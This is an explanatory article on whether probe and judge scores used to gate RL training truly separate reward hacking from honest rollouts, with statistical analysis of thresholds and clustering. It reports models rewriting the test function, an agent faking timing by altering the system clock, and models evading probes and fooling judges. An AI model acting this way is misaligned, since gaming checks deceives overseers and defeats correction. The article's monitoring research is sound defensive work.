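# Testing whether monitor scores separate misbehavior before using them to gate training

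## What is a monitor score, and how does it come to gate training?

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces many responses to a task, an automatic check gives each response a reward, and an update makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. One complete response or episode is called a rollout. The checks have flaws, and a model can exploit them to earn reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems whose grader calls a function named `run_tests()`. The model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name, and it learned to do so during training.

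Each of their coding runs produced about 100,000 rollouts (256 at each of 400 steps), far more than people could read. A monitor is a system that processes the rollouts instead and assigns each one a score for how likely it is to be misbehavior. A gate is a rule that uses this score to decide how the rollout enters training. Most gates compare the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes.

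### Scoring a rollout with a probe

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers at every layer. These lists are the model's activations, and a probe is a small classifier that computes a score from them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, this measures how far the activations extend in one direction.

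A much-used example is the deception probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues rebuilt it and described its training in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The experimenters feed the model the same simple factual statement as its own response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They discard the last five tokens of the response, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" without the word that would make the sentence true or false. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best predict which instruction preceded the response.

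To score a new rollout, the probe computes zₜ = w·hₜ + b for every token t of the response, where hₜ is the activations at that token, w is the learned weights and b is a learned constant. It averages these values and applies a squashing function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to turn the average z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a response has four tokens with values −0.4, 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. A gate flags this response if its threshold is 0.5 but lets it through if its threshold is 0.85.

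The squashing keeps the order of the scores but changes their spacing. A step from 0 to 1 in the average moves the score from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 4 to 5 moves it only from 0.98 to 0.99. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues found that probes with plain averages were highly sensitive to response length and that the model easily evaded them as its responses grew, so they switched to a probe that learns which tokens to weight most. The score of 0.69 estimates how likely the deceptive instruction was in the artificial training pairs, not how likely this rollout is to be misbehavior, which the probe can't measure directly.

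### Scoring a rollout with a judge

A judge is a language model prompted to rate another model's output. Wong and colleagues' prompt describes reward hacking in general terms, explains how the grader works without revealing the loophole, lists typical manipulations and defines several points on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 means a straightforward attempt at the task, a 5 means a mix of real effort and material aimed at the grader, and a 10 means no genuine attempt. A program inserts the task and the response into the prompt, and the judge returns one integer. Dividing it by 10 puts it in the same range as a probe score. A scale from 0 to 100 works the same way and gives finer ratings if the judge uses the intermediate values.

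METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to test judges on realistic work. It holds 10,919 transcripts of AI agents attempting software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, of which 1,014 were benign and 1,676 showed some behavior of concern, such as reward hacking or deliberate underperformance. The judges in METR's tests read each transcript in chunks and returned a score from 0 to 10 with a reason, but they rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which METR counts as poor calibration. Extreme scores could also be wrong. In one run, an agent tasked with speeding up a piece of code altered the system clock so that elapsed time appeared a thousand times shorter. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a 0 and credited it with "valid algorithmic optimizations".

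### Four kinds of gate

The most direct gate is a penalty subtracted from the reward of a flagged rollout. *Steering RL Training*, a related project with the same `run_tests()` loophole, set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, which cancels the reward a flagged hack gets for passing. Both projects trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its group, here 16 responses to the same problem. Responses below the average become less likely. A false alarm can therefore cancel the reward for an honest solution and also make the model less likely to produce that solution again. Wong and colleagues also tried a progressive penalty, which for probes grows in proportion to the score, with no sharp cutoff.

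Screening drops the flagged rollout from the update, so its reward doesn't count toward the group average and the model learns nothing from it. A false alarm wastes a useful example, and frequent alarms leave less data for each update.

With escalation, a flagged response goes to a better and more expensive labeler. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, simulated cheap labelers who prefer a deceptive answer when they fail to notice the deception, and expensive labelers who do notice. A probe chose which answers went to the expensive labelers. They gave an undetected lie a value of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1, so under their formula labelers picked an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time. They then trained the model on the resulting preferences. A false alarm therefore wastes expert time, and if the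 probe misses a lie, training rewards the lie. Monitor output can also go to the people who maintain the training tasks. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a judge that watched a frontier agent in real time as it trained and revealed hacks and bugs that staff could patch during the run.

The last kind of gate acts on data before the model trains on it. Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a fixed set of examples, and a filter removes the examples with the worst scores. *DataShield* (2026) scored such examples by projecting activations onto a direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 1,000 riskiest examples made attacks on the model succeed far more often, while fine-tuning it on the 1,000 least risky preserved its safety.

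### Counting a gate's errors

In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters rated 14 exploits and 35 honest failures, in which the agent failed at the task without cheating. The threshold stayed at 0.5, and only the wording of the prompt changed.

| Judge prompt | Exploits flagged | Exploits missed | Honest failures flagged | Honest failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
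| Version 5 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| Version 3 | 13 | 1 | 20 | 15 |

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving rollouts that the gate flags. It was 29% (4 of 14) with version 5 and 93% with version 3. The false positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that the gate flags, which was 0% with version 5 and 57% with version 3. AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random misbehaving rollout scores above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. With 14 exploits and 35 honest failures, there are 490 such pairs. The AUROC was 0.64 for version 5 and 0.70 for version 3, a modest difference in samples this small, even though the version 5 gate missed most of the exploits and the version 3 gate flagged most of the honest failures.

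An AUROC can also fall below chance. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard deception probe on ten datasets and obtained AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984. An AUROC of 0.374 means that honest responses tended to score higher than deceptive ones.

The base rate is the share of all rollouts that misbehave. In the table it is 14 of 49, but that reflects which episodes went into the comparison. METR gives the same warning about MALT, whose collectors searched for suspicious runs and prompted others to misbehave. In live training the base rate can change greatly. In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training, and after training with no monitor it hacked 79% of the time. One of Wong and colleagues' probes caught 51% of hacks and flagged 9.6% of honest rollouts on test data. At the first base rate, a gate with those rates would flag about 5 of the 9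 hacks in 10,000 rollouts, along with some 960 honest rollouts. At the second, about 95% of the rollouts it flagged would be hacks. Even with the same threshold and error rates, a penalty at the start of training would fall almost entirely on honest rollouts.

### Where thresholds come from

The most common method for setting the threshold starts from a tolerable false positive rate. The developer scores a set of honest validation examples and sets the threshold so that only, say, 5% of them exceed it. METR chose 5% because that produced roughly as many false alarms as its staff could review during an evaluation. At that setting, its best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of deliberate underperformance. Cundy and Gleave typically used targets between 0.01% and 10%.

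A target false positive rate holds only for data like the validation data. Wong and colleagues calibrated a deception probe on general deception datasets at nominal false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On responses from the coding tasks, the actual rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 39.7%. Error rates also depend on how the threshold is calculated. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. When Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reimplemented the method, they found that the released code had set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all calibration examples, when it should have used each response's average score. With the calibration corrected, the true positive rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

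Judges add another difficulty because their integer scale allows few thresholds. To reach the 5% target on the coding tasks, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 4 out of 10 for the judge GLM 5.1 and at 1 out of 10 for Kimi K2.5. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, even the strictest usable threshold flagged 11% of honest responses.

Other developers set the threshold in advance. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, applies a threshold of 0.5 to all its judges, and at that setting GPT-5 Nano flagged 35% of honest examples. Cooney and colleagues chose 8 out of 10 for their judge by hand. *Incident-Arena* (2026) sorts agent runs into tiers, with thresholds of 0.3 for questionable behavior and 0.85 for a deliberate exploit. The effect of a fixed threshold depends on where a particular judge's scores lie, as the two prompts in the table show.

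A percentile or rank cutoff fixes in advance how much material is flagged, so a filter that removes the top 5% of scores removes 5% of a clean dataset too. Percentiles do avoid sudden jumps in the amount removed. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026), which deals with noisy data and not with misbehavior, varied the share removed by rank because a slight increase in one threshold had caused the filter to remove more than 70% of all tokens.

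The division can also be fitted to the data. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes each response by the change it would cause in the model's weights, then applies K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a preset number of clusters, here two. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, inspects the 16 responses nearest each cluster's center to determine which cluster to label "hacking". K-means returns two clusters for any data with at least two distinct points. It also tends to produce clusters of similar size, which Wang and colleagues say is why detection dropped once more than 90% of responses were hacks.

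### Why a ranking is not enough

A good ranking is enough for some purposes, such as deciding which transcripts a reviewer should read first, but not for a gate. With a thresholded penalty at 5 out of 10, a rollout that scores 5 loses as much reward as one that scores 10, and a rollout that scores 4 loses nothing. This makes sense if the threshold separates misbehaving rollouts from the rest. AUROC cannot establish that, because it averages over all pairs of misbehaving and benign rollouts, and most pairs may be easy to rank. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%, so a one-point change in that rate moved more than a third of the falsified runs across the threshold.

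If a gap separated the scores of honest and misbehaving rollouts, a developer could move the threshold anywhere within it without changing how any rollout was classified. With the probe that Wong and colleagues tested on coding responses, however, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.48 to 0.29 raised the share of hacks caught from 13% to 51% to 88%, and false alarms rose too. The experimenters could see this because they had labels. A developer in the middle of a training run usually has only the pooled scores, and has to judge from them whether the threshold falls between two populations or through the middle of one.

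## How can a threshold create two classes where there is only one?

Suppose every rollout in a batch is honest. The monitor's scores still vary because some solutions are longer or more unusual than others, so any threshold within the range of scores puts some honest rollouts in a "high" group and the rest in a "low" group. The two groups can then look clearly distinct by standard measures of separation. A calculation with the normal distribution (the bell curve) shows how.

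### Splitting one bell curve

Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution, which has one peak, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its median is also 0, so a threshold there puts half the rollouts in each group.

1. The mean of the high group equals the height of the curve at the threshold divided by the share of rollouts above it, which is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.80. By symmetry, the low group has a mean of −0.80.
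2. The variance (the squared standard deviation) of all the scores is 1, and it is the sum of the variance between the groups and the variance within them. Each group's mean lies 0.80 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is 0.80² = 0.64. This leaves 0.36 within them, and each group has a standard deviation of √0.36 = 0.60.
3. The two means are 1.60 apart. Dividing this distance by the within-group standard deviation gives a separation of 2.65 (before rounding, 1.596 / 0.603).

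When both groups have the same standard deviation, this last figure equals Ashman's D, a common measure of separation. A widely used rule treats any D above 2 as a clean separation, so the split passes even though there is only one population.

If a developer labels the high group "misbehaving" and the low group "honest" and then checks the monitor against those labels, the AUROC is exactly 1, because every "misbehaving" score exceeds every "honest" one. Random scores split the same way would also give an AUROC of 1. A second monitor is a weak check too. If its scores are also normal and have a correlation of 0.8 with the first monitor's, it reaches an AUROC of 0.88 against the same labels, even if both monitors respond only to the length of the solution.

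### Rules that return two groups from any scores

A percentile cut flags a fixed share of the scores even when a dataset contains no misbehavior, and the two resulting groups can look well separated. If the cut takes the top 5% of a standard normal distribution, the flagged scores have a mean of 2.06 and the rest have a mean of −0.11. Ashman's D is 3.2, higher than for the median split, because the flagged scores lie close together.

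Otsu's method was developed to separate dark pixels from light ones in images, and *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* applies it to token scores. The method tries every threshold and keeps the one with the largest between-class variance, ω₀ω₁(μ₁ − μ₀)², where ω₀ and ω₁ are the shares of scores in the two classes and μ₀ and μ₁ are the class means. For a standard normal distribution, a threshold at the median gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.60² = 0.64, while a threshold one standard deviation higher gives 0.84 × 0.16 × 1.81² = 0.44. So if all the rollouts are honest and their scores are normally distributed, Otsu's method chooses the median and flags half of them.

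The between-class variance is then 64% of the total. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the class means are 0.25 and 0.75, and the between-class variance is 0.0625 out of 0.0833, or 75%. Real mixtures of two populations give similar figures, so a share this high doesn't show that there are two classes.

| Scores | Populations | Variance between Otsu's two classes |
|---|---|---|
| One normal distribution | 1 | 64% |
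| Two equal normal groups, means 2 standard deviations apart | 2 | 68% |
| One uniform distribution | 1 | 75% |
| Two equal normal groups, means 3 standard deviations apart | 2 | 75% |

A version of the method for more than two classes also splits data that has only one. If a developer requests three classes from a single normal distribution, it returns three, and they account for 81% of the variance.

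*KA2L* (2026), which studies what a language model knows rather than misbehavior, uses an equivalent rule to make training labels. It scores each question by semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of the model's answers varies over repeated samples. It then chooses the threshold that minimizes the squared error within the two classes and trains a probe to predict the resulting labels. *KA2L* also moved the threshold by up to 0.20 in either direction, measured the probe's AUROC again, and concluded that the original cutoff was a good one. This check can't establish that there are two classes, because a probe that tracks a continuous score can predict which side of a threshold a question falls on wherever the threshold lies.

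K-means clustering can also split a single class in two. The algorithm starts with two centers, assigns each score to the nearer one, moves each center to the mean of its scores, and repeats until nothing changes. On a single score, the best two-cluster solution is the same as Otsu's, so for honest rollouts with normal scores the centers settle near −0.80 and 0.80. With several measurements per rollout, the split can run in any direction in which the data vary. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which K-means is set to find three clusters in data with only two real groups. It has to divide one of the real groups, and the cut is clean because the algorithm searches for the partition with the most variation between clusters.

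A penalty can also split each group of responses at its own mean. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems whose test function the models could rewrite. They scored each response by how far its activations extended in a "shortcut" direction, extracted from pairs of sentences that differed mainly in that concept. They then converted each score to z, the number of standard deviations it lay above or below the mean for responses to the same prompt. One version of the method subtracted 2z from the reward of each response above the mean and did not penalize the others.

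Even if every rollout in the group is honest, roughly half of them lose reward. In a group of 16 with normally distributed scores, the rollout with the highest monitor score is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so it loses about 3.6 points of reward. A correct solution earns 3.5 in this setup, so the penalty can cancel the entire reward for honest work.

GRPO then amplifies the differences. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (2025) explains. The result is the rollout's advantage, which determines how much more or less likely the update makes the response. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, but the penalty makes the rewards unequal. The table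 shows this for four honest, correct rollouts with shortcut scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Shortcut score | z | Reward after penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.34 | 3.50 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 3.50 | +0.82 |
| 3 | +0.45 | 2.61 | 0.00 |
| 4 | +1.34 | 0.82 | −1.63 |

Wu and Tang penalize only high scores so that low-scoring rollouts don't gain an advantage, but here the two lowest gain one anyway because the penalties lower the group's mean reward. To keep tiny score differences from producing large penalties, they calculate z with a standard deviation of at least 0.1. This works when the rewards already differ for other reasons, but if they are otherwise equal, GRPO scales the small penalties back up when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 then produce exactly the advantages in the table.

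The shortcut score ranked hacks well in these experiments, with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for control directions such as verbosity and formality. The labels were reliable because a rewritten test function is easy to recognize. This is good evidence that the score separates hacks from other rollouts when a group contains both, but the rule can still divide a group that contains no hacks.

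### When a few rollouts do misbehave

Even with two real populations, a gate can flag mostly honest rollouts. Take the 5% false positive rate that Wong and colleagues targeted, and suppose that the gate catches 80% of misbehavior and that 1% of 10,000 rollouts misbehave:

- 100 rollouts misbehave, and the gate flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 rollouts are honest, and the gate flags 495 of them.
- Of the 575 flagged rollouts, 80 misbehave, which is 14%.

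The share of flagged rollouts that misbehave is bT / (bT + (1 − b)F), where b is the base rate of misbehavior, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. With these error rates, the base rate must reach 5.9% before half of the flagged rollouts misbehave. If no rollout misbehaves, the gate still flags 500 honest ones.

This is a good monitor by the usual standards. If both populations' scores are normal with equal standard deviations, these error rates correspond to a separation of 2.49 and an AUROC of 0.96. The separation is real, but it is smaller than the 2.65 that came from cutting a single population in half. A stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 0.5% raises the share of flagged rollouts that misbehave to about 48%, but the gate then catches only 46% of the misbehavior.

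Otsu's method would do much worse on the same scores. A group that makes up 1% of the rollouts hardly affects the between-class variance, so the threshold stays near the middle of the honest rollouts' scores. The gate would flag nearly half of the honest rollouts, and only about 2% of the flagged rollouts would be misbehaving.

### Testing a difference that the split produced

A developer might test whether the mean scores of the two groups differ significantly. With 100 honest rollouts split at the median, a standard t-test gives a statistic of about 13, when about 2 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 rollouts it gives about 132. This result is not evidence of two classes, because the test is valid only if the groups were chosen without looking at the scores. Neuroscientists call this error circular analysis, or double dipping, because it uses the same data to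 form a hypothesis and to test it.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 100 observations from one population, divided them into three clusters with a standard algorithm and tested a random pair of clusters for a difference in means. Over 2,000 repetitions, the p-values were far too small. In Chen and Gao's simulations, a standard test found a nonexistent difference 85% to 100% of the time. Biologists often make this mistake when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test the same cells for differences between the clusters.

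Holding out half of the data doesn't fix the problem. Gao and colleagues formed clusters on one half, assigned each observation in the other half to the nearest cluster, and tested only the second half. The p-values were still far too small because the assignment depended on the same values being tested. The same problem arises if a developer chooses a threshold on Monday's rollouts and applies it to Tuesday's. If both days' scores are standard normal and the threshold is the median, the means of Tuesday's two groups also differ by 2.65 within-group standard deviations.

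An ordinary p-value is the probability that two groups chosen in advance would differ at least this much by chance. Selective inference corrects it by calculating that probability only over data sets in which the algorithm would have formed the same two clusters. To identify these data sets, Gao and colleagues move the two clusters closer together or farther apart, leave everything else in place, and work out at which distances the algorithm still returns the same clusters. In one of their examples, the observed cluster means were 4 apart, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. The corrected p-value is then the chance of a distance of 4 or more divided by the chance of a distance of 2.8 or more. If those chances were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the ordinary p-value would be 0.0001 and the corrected one 0.1, which is not significant.

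Chen and Witten extended the correction to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapted it to one measurement at a time, so a developer who clusters rollouts on several measurements could test whether one monitor's mean score differs between two clusters.

These methods generally require the variance of the data, which developers rarely know. When real clusters exist, the distance between them inflates a variance estimate from the pooled data, and the test then misses real differences. Chen and Gao avoid estimating the variance by randomly redrawing the observations in the two clusters while keeping their overall mean and spread fixed. They then compare the observed difference with the differences in the redrawn data sets that yield the same clusters.

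The corrections leave two problems for monitor scores. They assume normally distributed data, but a probe's scores can concentrate near 0 and 1, and a judge may return only a few distinct integers. More fundamentally, a significant result doesn't imply two populations, because the statistical model behind these tests allows each observation its own true mean. If rollouts differ by degree along one continuum, the high half has a higher true average than the low half, and a valid test with enough data will detect that difference.

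### Gradient fingerprints

Labels from outside the score offer better protection against splitting one class into two, but how a detector uses them matters. GRIFT, Wang and colleagues' gradient-fingerprint detector of reward hacking, groups responses into two K-means clusters and uses GPT-5.3 to label them. The cluster with the larger share of clean ratings becomes the non-hacking cluster and the other becomes the hacking cluster, even if all the responses are honest. If GPT-5.3 rated 16 of 16 responses clean in one cluster and 15 of 16 in the other, the second would count as hacking.

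To get outside labels, the experimenters used a counterfactual test on math and code problems whose prompts leaked the solution. They replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one and ran the model again. They labeled a response non-hacking if the model was right both times, and hacking if it was right only with the correct solution in the prompt. In a third dataset, AR-LSAT, the model could earn reward by guessing the answers to multiple-choice logic problems. GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound, which is weaker protection because it relies on another judge.

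On code, GPT-5.3 rated 94% to 100% of the responses it read from the non-hacking cluster as clean, but only 55% to 59% of the cluster was clean by the counterfactual test. Part of this gap may come from choosing responses nearest the cluster's center, which may be its clearest cases. The clusters were still informative, since only about 9% of the hacking cluster was clean by the same test. In math, the two kinds of label agreed better early in training, but by step 20, 92% of all responses were hacks and more than half of the "non-hacking" cluster failed the counterfactual test.

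The number of clusters was also a choice. On the math data at step 10, K-means reached an F1 score of 0.75 with two clusters, 0.72 with three and 0.63 with four. (F1 combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flagged responses that are hacks, and 1 is perfect.) HDBSCAN, which determines the number of clusters itself, and two forms of spectral clustering all scored 0.5651. The identical scores are probably not a coincidence, and these algorithms may all have returned the same trivial grouping, such as a single large cluster. On AR-LSAT, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and forcing the responses into two groups made detection worse.

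GRIFT was still useful as a filter. When the experimenters used it to select math responses for further training, 88% of the selected responses passed the counterfactual test. The resulting model solved 37.1% of problems without relying on the leak, compared with 32.0% after random selection and 48.4% for a model trained without leaks. These results come from checkpoints where hacking was present. On an honest model, K-means would still return two clusters, and only the counterfactual test could show that neither consisted of hacks.

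### Reasoning effort

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduced the detector TRACE in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, based on the idea that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the task. TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer at each one and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward after a few lines, so its response gets a high score. TRACE flags any response that scores above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

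If the initial model's scores were symmetric around their average, this rule would flag about half of its responses, even though the method assumes that the initial model doesn't hack. The TRACE paper gives a reason to expect fewer false alarms later. The baseline reflects the effort needed on the easiest problems, so honest solutions to harder ones should score lower. In the paper's experiments, the average score of models trained without loopholes mostly stayed flat, and with GRPO it fell. The paper warns that the average could rise if a model learned to write long reasoning after it already had the answer. If the initial model already hacked, the baseline would be too high and TRACE would miss hacks.

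They suggest calibrating the threshold on clean examples or using a percentile, but test neither. A percentile of the scores on clean examples would set the false positive rate, whereas a percentile of the scores in the training batch would flag the same share of responses whether or not any were hacks.

The outside labels again come from counterfactual tests. For leaked answers, the experimenters supplied a wrong answer and checked whether the model failed. For loopholes in the automatic checker, they ran the response through a version without the loophole. They also trained models in clean environments to get a comparison sample of scores without hacking. In a harder test, all responses came from one model, and the honest examples also included its correct answers to loophole-free problems. TRACE reached an F1 score near 1 on math and about 0.6 on code, while a judge that read the reasoning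 reached about 0.7 on math and less than 0.1 on code.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also applied K-means to the TRACE scores to search for unknown loopholes. They showed both clusters to a language model, which correctly identified the leaked answers. But their prompt had already explained that the data contained hacking and regular cases, and that the hacking cases typically had hints at the start of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the clusters alone can expose a loophole. The counterfactual labels are more convincing, because the responses they marked as hacking and honest separated into two groups by TRACE score once the model had started to hack. K-means would also have returned two clusters before the model started hacking.

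## What would count as a real separation?

The claim that a monitor's scores separate honest rollouts from misbehaving ones can mean three different things:

- The distribution of scores has two modes, or peaks, with a valley between them.
- The scores come from two components, which are populations of rollouts with different score distributions.
- The scores agree with independent labels of misbehavior, such as those from a counterfactual test.

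A gate needs scores that agree with the labels, and neither two peaks nor two populations guarantee that. Suppose a batch mixes Python and C++ solutions, and a probe's raw outputs average 0 for Python and 4 for C++, with a standard deviation of 1 in each language. The outputs come from two populations and have two clear peaks. But if half of the solutions in each language are hacks, and hacking doesn't change the probe's output, the AUROC is 0.5, and a gate with its threshold between the peaks would penalize C++ solutions whether or not they are hacks.

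Scores can also agree with the labels without having two peaks or a gap. Suppose half the rollouts are honest, with scores spaced evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other half contain misbehavior, with scores spaced evenly between 0.5 and 1. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.5 makes no errors. But the pooled scores are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so their distribution doesn't show where the threshold belongs.

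### Two populations with one peak

A score can distinguish two groups well even when their combined scores have only one peak. Height is an example, although statistics teachers often use it to illustrate a distribution with two peaks. In 1975 Brian Joiner lined up his students at Penn State by height, and the rows formed two humps, which he attributed to the mix of men and women. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) checked this explanation against a US health survey of people in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. An equal mix of two normal curves with these values has only one peak. But a random man from these curves is taller than a random woman 90% of the time, so height used as a monitor for sex would have an AUROC of 0.90.

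If two normal groups have equal sizes and equal standard deviations, the pooled distribution has two peaks only when the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. Schilling and colleagues proved this from the shape of the normal curve, which bends downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward farther out. The pooled curve is symmetric, so it is level at the midpoint between the two means. If the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each, so both curves bend upward there and the midpoint is a valley. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downward there and the midpoint is the only peak.

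This limit, a separation of 2 within-group standard deviations, corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, which is the chance that a random misbehaving score exceeds a random honest one. In the same units, the difference between two such scores has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is positive is the share of a standard normal curve below 2/√2 = 1.41, or 92%. R Documentation's *AUC*, a help page for a statistics program, gives the reverse conversion, separation = √2 × z(AUROC), where z(AUROC) is the point below which that share of a standard normal curve lies.

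So a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 can have a single-peaked score distribution even when half of the rollouts are hacks. At a separation of 2.2, just above the limit, the valley is hard to see because it is less than 3% lower than the peaks. A valley as deep as the one in Joiner's photograph, 36% below the peaks, requires a separation of about 3, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98.

### Rare misbehavior

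When one group is much smaller than the other, its peak can disappear into the slope of the larger group's curve. Holzmann and Vollmer (2008) gave the condition for groups of any size with equal standard deviations. Let p be the smaller group's share of the rollouts and d half the separation. If d is greater than 1, the distribution has two peaks exactly when

ln((1 − p)/p) < 2 ln(d − √(d² − 1)) + 2d√(d² − 1).

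The condition comes from finding where the pooled curve is level. With a standard deviation of 1 and means at −d for the larger group and d for the smaller, the curve is level at any point x where ln((1 − p)/p) = ln((d − x)/(d + x)) + 2dx. As x increases from −d to d, the right side falls, rises to a local maximum at x = √(d² − 1), and falls again. Its value at that maximum is the right side of the condition. If the left side is smaller than this maximum, the curve is level at two peaks and the valley between them. If it is larger, the curve is level only at the larger group's peak.

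For a 10% minority, the left side is ln 9 = 2.20. At a separation of 3.4, d is 1.7 and the right side is −2.25 + 4.67 = 2.43, which is larger than the left side, so there are two peaks. At 3.3, the right side is 2.16, which is smaller, so there is one peak. The change from one peak to two occurs at a separation of about 3.31.

| Share of rollouts that misbehave | Separation needed for two peaks | AUROC at that separation |
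|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.990 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.994 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 0.998 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 0.9995 |

A single peak in a monitor's scores is weak evidence against the monitor, especially early in training. The monitor in the earlier example with a 1% base rate had a separation of 2.49 and an AUROC of 0.96, but its scores would have a single peak because the misbehaving rollouts would only thicken the upper tail. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked about 0.1% of the time, so even a nearly perfect monitor's scores might have no second peak.

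The table assumes that the two groups have equal standard deviations. A minority is easier to see when its scores are tightly bunched. Schilling and colleagues calculated that for a 30% minority to be visible, the distance between the means must be at least 1.36 times the sum of the two standard deviations when these are equal, but only 0.96 times the sum when the minority's standard deviation is 0.6 times the majority's.

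### One population with two peaks

A sample from one population can have two peaks by chance. In a photograph from 1914, 175 students at a Connecticut college stand in rows by height. The rows form two humps, although all the students were men and were measured in stocking feet. Rounding can also create a peak. When 77 men in a class at the University of California, Davis, reported their heights, the numbers spiked at six feet, probably because men an inch or two shorter rounded up. A judge that overuses certain ratings can produce a false peak in the same way.

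A probe's scores can have two peaks even with unlimited data and no rounding, because of the squashing function that turns the raw output, or logit, into a score. *Unit-log-symmetric models* (Vila, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that when the raw outputs are normal with a mean of 0, the scores have one peak if the variance is 2 or less and two peaks if it is greater than 2. The raw outputs have one peak in both cases.

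Suppose every rollout is honest and the raw outputs have a variance of 4, so their standard deviation is 2.

1. Squashing packs a wide range of large raw outputs into a narrow range of scores near 1. At a raw output of 3.83, which becomes a score of 0.979, it packs them 12 times as tightly as it does at 0.
2. At 3.83 the bell curve is only 16% as high as it is at 0.
3. The scores are therefore about 12 × 0.16 = 1.9 times as dense at 0.979 as at 0.5. By symmetry, there is an equal peak at 0.021.

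In a histogram with ten bars, the two outer bars would each hold 13.6% of the rollouts and the two middle bars would each hold 8.0%. A developer could easily take this for a group of honest rollouts and a group of hacks.

The limit of 2 comes from an equation in Frederic and Lad's *Two Moments of the Logitnormal Distribution*, which traces the result to a 1949 paper by the statistician N. L. Johnson. The peaks and valleys lie at the solutions of z = σ²(2s − 1) + μ, where z is the raw output, s is the score, and μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the raw outputs. If μ is 0, then z = 0 is always a solution. Near that point 2s − 1 is about z/2, so the right side rises σ²/2 times as fast as the left. When σ² is greater than 2, the right side is therefore larger just above 0, but it can never exceed σ², so the two sides are equal again at some larger z. By symmetry, there is also a solution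 below 0. If the mean isn't 0, the raw outputs need a larger variance for the scores to form two peaks. With a mean of −2, which corresponds to a score of 0.12, the variance must exceed about 5.2.

Squashing can also hide a real division. Suppose two equal-sized groups have raw outputs with means of 4 and 7 and standard deviations of 1. The distribution of raw outputs has two peaks, and the valley between them is 36% lower than the peaks. After squashing, nearly all of the scores are above 0.9, and they form a single peak just below 1.

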